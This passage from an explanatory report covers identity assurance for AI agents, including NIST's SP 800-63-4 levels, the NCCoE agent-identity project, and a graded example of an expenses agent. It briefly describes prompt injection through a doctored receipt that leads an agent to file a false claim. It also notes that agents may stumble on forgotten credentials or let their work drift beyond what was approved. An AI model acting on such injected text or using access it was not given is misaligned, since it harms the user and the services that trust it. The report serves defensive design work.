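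At one level of the contest, 809 of 1,293 prompts led all 14 models to pay the one approved recipient. The policy allowed those payments, but they are hard to judge because, as Uchibeke points out, the policy's approval doesn't show whether the person asking was entitled to them.

David C repeats a rule from an online discussion that a model reading someone's text should have only that person's privileges. Under this rule, Ana's agent couldn't file claims while reading mail from strangers. It could extract the hotel's name, the date and the amount for a separate program to file, but the amount could still be false. To catch a false amount, the accounting service would need evidence from outside the agent, such as a matching charge on Ana's company card.

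## NIST's project and identity assurance for agents

A matching card charge would show the accounting service that Ana paid for a hotel, but not how much to trust the name on the expense claim. Identity assurance is the degree of justified confidence that an identity claim is true. NIST grades it for people in its *Digital Identity Guidelines*, and since February 2026 it has been asking how the same principles apply to AI agents.

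### Three scales for people

NIST (2025) finished the fourth revision of the guidelines, SP 800-63-4, in July 2025, after almost four years and nearly 6,000 comments. The guidelines use three scales, each from 1 to 3. The Identity Assurance Level (IAL) measures how well an organisation has checked a person's identity, and the Authentication Assurance Level (AAL) measures the strength of the sign-in. The Federation Assurance Level (FAL) applies when one organisation signs a person in and vouches for her to another in a signed message, called an assertion. All three apply if Ana signs in at her employer and the employer's server vouches for her to the accounting service.

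| Level | Proof of identity (IAL) | Sign-in (AAL) | Passed-on assertion (FAL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The organisation checks the person's details against reliable records and takes steps to link them to her | One factor is enough | A bearer assertion, which may be valid at several services |
| 2 | More evidence, and a stricter check that it belongs to her | Two different factors, with a phishing-resistant option | Valid at one service only, with protection against an attacker who inserts a stolen assertion |
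| 3 | An on-site session with trained staff, who also collect a biometric such as a face image | Two different factors, phishing resistance and a key that nobody can export | She also proves to the receiving service that she controls a key or other authenticator |

At AAL2, NIST requires a service to offer at least one phishing-resistant method, but Ana may still choose a password and an app code. Federal agencies must require their own staff to use phishing-resistant sign-in. At AAL3, NIST requires everyone to use a phishing-resistant authenticator with a private key that can't leave it, so synced passkeys don't qualify.

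The scales are separate because a service may need a high level on one but not on another. NIST's *Change Log* gives the example of strong authentication under a pseudonym. A whistleblowing site could require AAL3 to protect an informant's account from takeover without learning the informant's name.

### Where software falls outside the scales

Ana can sign in at AAL3 to approve her expenses agent, but the agent's own connection has no official assurance level. NIST says its guidelines don't explicitly address machine-to-machine authentication or connected devices. It gave the guidelines their present name in the third revision, in 2017, partly so that later revisions could cover device identity and machine-to-machine authentication, but the fourth revision didn't add them.

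Some of the requirements would also suit an agent. A sender-constrained token roughly meets the FAL3 requirement, since whoever presents the token must prove to the receiving service that they hold a key. A key in a security chip could meet the AAL3 requirement that the key not be exportable. The IAL scale is the hardest to adapt, because an agent has no passport or face to compare with a record. The closest equivalent is to check the organisation that runs the agent.

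The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) reviewed submissions from companies and other groups to a different NIST inquiry and found a consensus that SP 800-63 is the foundation but is incomplete for agents. Several respondents wanted each agent to have its own verifiable credentials, limited permissions and revocation at machine speed.

### The February concept paper

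The National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), part of NIST, builds example systems from commercial products and publishes instructions for copying them. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked whether the NCCoE should do the same for agents and what the example system should contain. They accepted comments from 5 February to 2 April.

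| Theme | Some of the questions | What they mean for Ana's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | What information does an agent's identity need? Should it be fixed or change with the task? | Does the name cover the program, one running copy or the work on November's receipts? |
| Authentication | What counts as strong authentication for an agent? How should operators issue, update and revoke keys? | Is a one-hour certificate enough if software can copy its key? |
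| Authorization | How can an operator grant the least privilege if it can't predict what the agent will need? | Does the agent need all of Ana's mail or only the receipts? |
| Audit | How can logs record actions and intent in a form that exposes tampering? How can an action lead back to a person's approval? | Can the employer show who approved the €84 claim? |
| Prompt injection | What helps prevent it, and what limits the damage afterwards? | What can the agent still do after reading the doctored hotel receipt? |

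Among their authorization questions, Booth and colleagues ask how to judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined, and whether its user may see the result. Suppose the expenses agent may read ten colleagues' travel bookings. Each booking is harmless and would pass a permission check on its own, but together they might reveal that the company is negotiating to buy a firm in Lisbon.

The paper lists OAuth, SPIFFE and the Model Context Protocol as possible building blocks, along with three standards that have had little or no part in Ana's case so far. OpenID Connect adds signed information about the user's identity to OAuth. The System for Cross-domain Identity Management (SCIM) lets one system create, update and remove accounts in others, so the employer could use it to delete a retired agent's accounts everywhere at once. Next Generation Access Control describes users, data and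 rules as a graph, and can change the rules in response to events. The project will also apply NIST's guidelines on digital identity, on protecting tokens, and on zero trust, the principle that a system shouldn't trust a request merely because it comes from inside the network.

Booth and colleagues limit the first stage to agents in enterprises, where an organisation has more control over the agent and the systems it uses. Their three possible use cases are office work, security analysis and software development. They leave external agents from untrusted sources for a possible later stage.

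Ana's agent falls partly within the project's scope. Her employer controls the agent, her mail and the travel system, so the work involving them fits the project well. The accounting service belongs to another company, where the agent is an outsider backed by a contract. The hotel's website has no such contract and falls outside the first stage. NIST is starting with the easier half of the problem, which is sensible for a laboratory demonstration but leaves out the services with the least information about the agents visiting them.

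### The responses and the August warnings

The concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project's web page, announces a summary of them on a new online resource hub. (The page now writes "SI", for "super intelligence", where the concept paper wrote "AI".)

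NIST also drew on the comments for its August post, *Back to the Future*, which warns against five practices. These include giving an agent a person's own password and equipping agents with fixed API keys and long-lived tokens. NIST notes that people often leave the keys and tokens readable in configuration files, notes and logs, and that operators who run agents only briefly don't always shorten the life of the credentials to match.

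Overly broad access is an old problem that NIST expects agents to make worse. An agent given a general instruction may try several ways to reach its goal and may find a forgotten credential along the way. The fourth practice is running an agent on an employee's computer under her own account, which also makes it hard for the company to keep a central register of its agents. NIST doesn't expect people to stop running agents locally, so it recommends confining the agents to a sandbox or to a secured harness, the software around the model that controls what it can reach. The last practice is relying too much on human approval, which leads to the approval fatigue that Ana would experience with ninety prompts.

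NIST concedes that most of this advice is decades old. A commenter on the post from Atsign, a company that has its own identity product for agents, argued that each bad practice survives because it was the fastest way to get an agent working, and that guidance won't change this. NIST partly agrees, at least about consumers, whom it expects to keep sharing passwords until the secure method is also easy.

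The post also shows how quickly the list of standards is growing. Booth and colleagues didn't mention WIMSE in February, but by August NIST was recommending attention to it, as well as to Rich Authorization Requests, transaction tokens and the grant by Parecki and colleagues that carries a user's identity.

In the other NIST inquiry, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked about the security of agents in general. In *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) found wide agreement that agents bring new threats, and that basic security principles remain relevant but need adapting. This supports NIST's decision to build on existing standards. However, the respondents to both inquiries were self-selected, and some sell the kind of identity system they recommend.

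### What NIST has delivered so far

On 27 October, NIST published the second post in the series, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), which Booth wrote with Fisher, Galluzzo and Tom Clancy. It shifts the series' focus from bad practices to design. NIST had promised in the August post that this sequel would cover the identity and authorization principles needed for agent systems that last.

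| Output | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Concept paper | Published in February |
| Summary of comments and resource hub | Published |
| Posts on bad practices and design tenets | Published in August and October |
| Laboratory demonstration | Planned |
| Practice guide with build instructions | Promised as the final product |

Galluzzo still called the demonstration "planned" in the announcement of a talk on 10 November. The project page lists the status as "Soliciting Comments" and invites feedback on a rolling basis. NIST therefore offers operators questions, warnings and principles, but not yet a tested design for an agent's identity.

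On 15 September, NIST (2026) issued related final guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens, which the concept paper had already named as an input. *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026) reports that the guidelines cover how agencies and cloud providers should issue, verify and revoke tokens, including those for API access. They are directly relevant to thefts like the one from Drift, whatever kind of software holds the token.

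### Seven things to grade

The proposals for agents overlap enough to suggest what an assurance scale would have to measure.

Identity assurance for an agent would start with its operator. In *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026), SpruceID, a company that makes digital identity software, says an agent's identity should name the organisation that owns it and be traceable to a legally responsible person. SpruceID also wants the identity to describe the agent's hardware and software, which calls for attestation. Inside the organisation, somebody has to answer for each agent. SC Media's *AI agents make identity the front line of enterprise security* (2026) lists assigning a human owner to every agent among the next steps for companies that have just found out how many they run.

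Each agent also needs its own key. The US National Security Agency advises developers to give every agent unique keys or certificates, keep a trusted registry, and deny access to any agent or key outside it, according to *What the NSA Agentic AI Advisory Actually Requires*, an article on Permit.io's website. The AAL3 rule against exporting keys is a reasonable model for how strongly to protect them.

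Booth and colleagues want to link agents to specific users so that delegation leaves a record. The OpenID Foundation (2026), replying to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, counts weak revocation and manual key registration as failures in how organisations govern trust. Investigators also need to be able to use the logs afterwards. Kotz, in *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*, reports that two industry coalitions asked for durable logs that separate what a person intended from what the agent did. Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) covers logging, monitoring and revocation together in a worked example of an invoice-processing agent.

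The low and high levels in the next table are illustrative and don't come from NIST or any other standards body. The last column shows how Ana's agent rates with the SPIFFE certificate and OAuth tokens described earlier.

| Requirement | Low level | High level | Ana's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified operator | The operator controls a domain name | An independent body has checked the legal entity and who may act for it | Low: the service trusts a key for employer.example |
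| Registered owner | The register lists the agent but no responsible person | It names a person, and someone takes over when she leaves | Low: the SPIRE registration has no field for Ana |
| Protected key | Software can read and copy the key | The key can't leave its hardware | Low: the agent holds its key in readable form |
| Attested software | The operator vouches for it | The service can verify evidence about the code, settings and model | Between the two: SPIRE checks the container image, but not the model |
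| Recorded delegation | The agent uses Ana's password or session | The token names both and limits the agent's rights | High at the accounting service, low at the hotel |
| Prompt revocation | Access ends when credentials expire | Every service refuses the agent within a minute | Low: up to 70 minutes |
| Usable logs | Entries name only a user or a shared account | Entries link the action, agent, user and approval, and reveal tampering | Between the two: they name Ana and the agent, but not the receipt behind a claim |

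The 70 minutes are a worst case. Suppose the employer deletes the agent's registration just after SPIRE has issued a new certificate, which then works for another hour. If the authorization server checks only the certificate, it could issue a last ten-minute access token just before the hour ends:

60 minutes + 10 minutes = 70 minutes.

The employer can cut this to ten minutes by also telling the authorization server to refuse the agent, and can cut it further if the accounting service rejects tokens it has already received.

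Ana's employer could raise some of the low grades in an afternoon. Adding an owner to the register requires a database field and a rule for what happens when the owner leaves. Moving the agent's key into hardware is more work, because the agent's software would have to request signatures from a separate component.

Adding the seven grades into one score would be a mistake, for the same reason that NIST keeps its three scales separate. The requirements also depend on each other. If a thief copies the agent's key, the delegation record will show the thief's claims as coming from Ana's agent, and the logs will preserve the error. A high grade for logs is therefore less useful when the key has a low one.

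The grades an agent needs depend on what it can do. Low grades throughout may be acceptable for an agent that only looks up exchange rates. An agent that can change where a company sends its reimbursements should have a protected key and fast revocation before its other grades are raised.

Assurance is harder to judge when several companies are involved. In a comment on NIST's August post, a reader from Hushmesh, another identity company, argued that an agent inherits all the weaknesses of the organisation that runs it, including its administrators and its handling of keys. If Ana's agent calls an agent at a travel agency, which calls one at an airline, the airline depends on all three organisations. A careless administrator at any of them could make its agent less trustworthy, even if its certificates are excellent.

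### Checking a company as well as its domain

The accounting service can see that the agent's certificate belongs to employer.example. GoDaddy's proposed Agent Name Service, which the Technology Policy Institute mentions, would likewise base agents' identities on domain names. A domain is cheap and easy to check, but it doesn't identify the company that owns it, show whether that company still exists, or establish whom to pursue over a fraudulent claim.

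The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) offers a way to find out. It oversees the Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), a 20-character code that banks and regulators use to tell companies apart. A public database gives the legal name and address for each code, and often the parent company. Because the codes are public, anyone could quote the employer's LEI. GLEIF therefore also runs a signed version, the verifiable LEI or vLEI, which works as a chain:

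1. GLEIF approves an organisation as an issuer and signs a credential for it.
2. The issuer confirms that the employer has an LEI in good standing. It also checks the identities of the people who will act for the employer, at IAL2 or higher on NIST's scale.
3. The issuer signs a credential that ties the LEI to keys under the employer's control.
4. People at the employer can receive further credentials that state their role, such as finance director.
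5. The accounting service follows the signatures back to GLEIF, confirms that nobody has revoked a credential in the chain, and looks up the company in the database.

The standard role credentials are for people, so the chain stops one step before the agent. The employer could use its vLEI keys to sign a statement that a particular SPIRE authority belongs to it. The accounting service could then connect the expenses agent's certificate to a registered company, but it and the employer would have to agree on the statement's format.

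This adds little for the accounting service, which checked the employer when the two companies signed their contract. It would be more useful to the hotel, which has never dealt with the employer. With a verified company name, the hotel would know where to send a complaint, or an invoice for a room the agent booked by mistake.

A vLEI doesn't show that the company is honest. A shell company can obtain an LEI, and so can a business that runs badly designed agents. Companies have to renew the LEI every year, usually for a fee. A private person can't get an LEI unless she is acting in business, so if Ana ran the same agent at home for her own hotel bills, she would need a different proof, probably from a digital identity wallet. A website that admitted only agents with a vLEI would block hers.

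### Whether tested behaviour should count

An agent could have high grades on all seven requirements and still file the false €180 claim. The Box Commons' *Comment on NCCoE AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) concludes that an agent's identity is incomplete without evidence that it behaves safely. The organisation wants agents to pass a behavioural certification, linked to insurance, before they may act in sensitive settings, and asked the NCCoE to make this a fourth use case.

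Several readers of NIST's August post had similar worries. One wrote that permissions limit what an agent can do but not what it does within those limits. Another pointed out that an agent can switch tools or hand work to a second agent, so each authorization can remain valid while the work drifts from what the user approved.

These readers are right about the gap, but making behaviour part of identity could make misbehaving agents harder to deal with. A service needs to be able to identify bad agents at least as much as good ones, so it can block them and find their operators. If an agent lost its identity after failing a test, its operator would have a reason to run it without one.

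Test results also go out of date faster than names, because the employer may change the model, the instructions or the tools at any time. Even without a change, a result from one setting may not apply in another. In the test by Ahmed and colleagues, for example, Claude Opus 4.8 did far better on misspelled domains than on unencrypted connections. The meaning of a certificate marked "passed the phishing test" would therefore depend on which cases the test contained.

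Supporters of certification can answer that the same is true of people. A driving licence doesn't guarantee good driving on a particular day, but most countries still require a test, and one commenter on NIST's post proposed licensing agents in the same way. The comparison is fair, except that a supplier's update can change a licensed agent overnight.

The Box Commons' proposal would use certification to decide what an agent may do, which doesn't require the test result to be part of the agent's name. It would be better for a testing body to sign a separate statement giving the version it tested, the date, the conditions and the failure rate. The accounting service could require this statement for claims above €1,000 but not for an €84 train ticket. If the employer changed the model, the statement would lapse and the agent would lose the higher limit but keep its name and record.

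The remaining disagreement is about whether tests predict how often an agent would misuse its permissions in real work. If they did, insurers and services would have good reason to demand them. Booth and colleagues plan to track the prompts and data sources behind an agent's actions, which could help settle the question. However, behavioural testing isn't among the areas they propose to explore.
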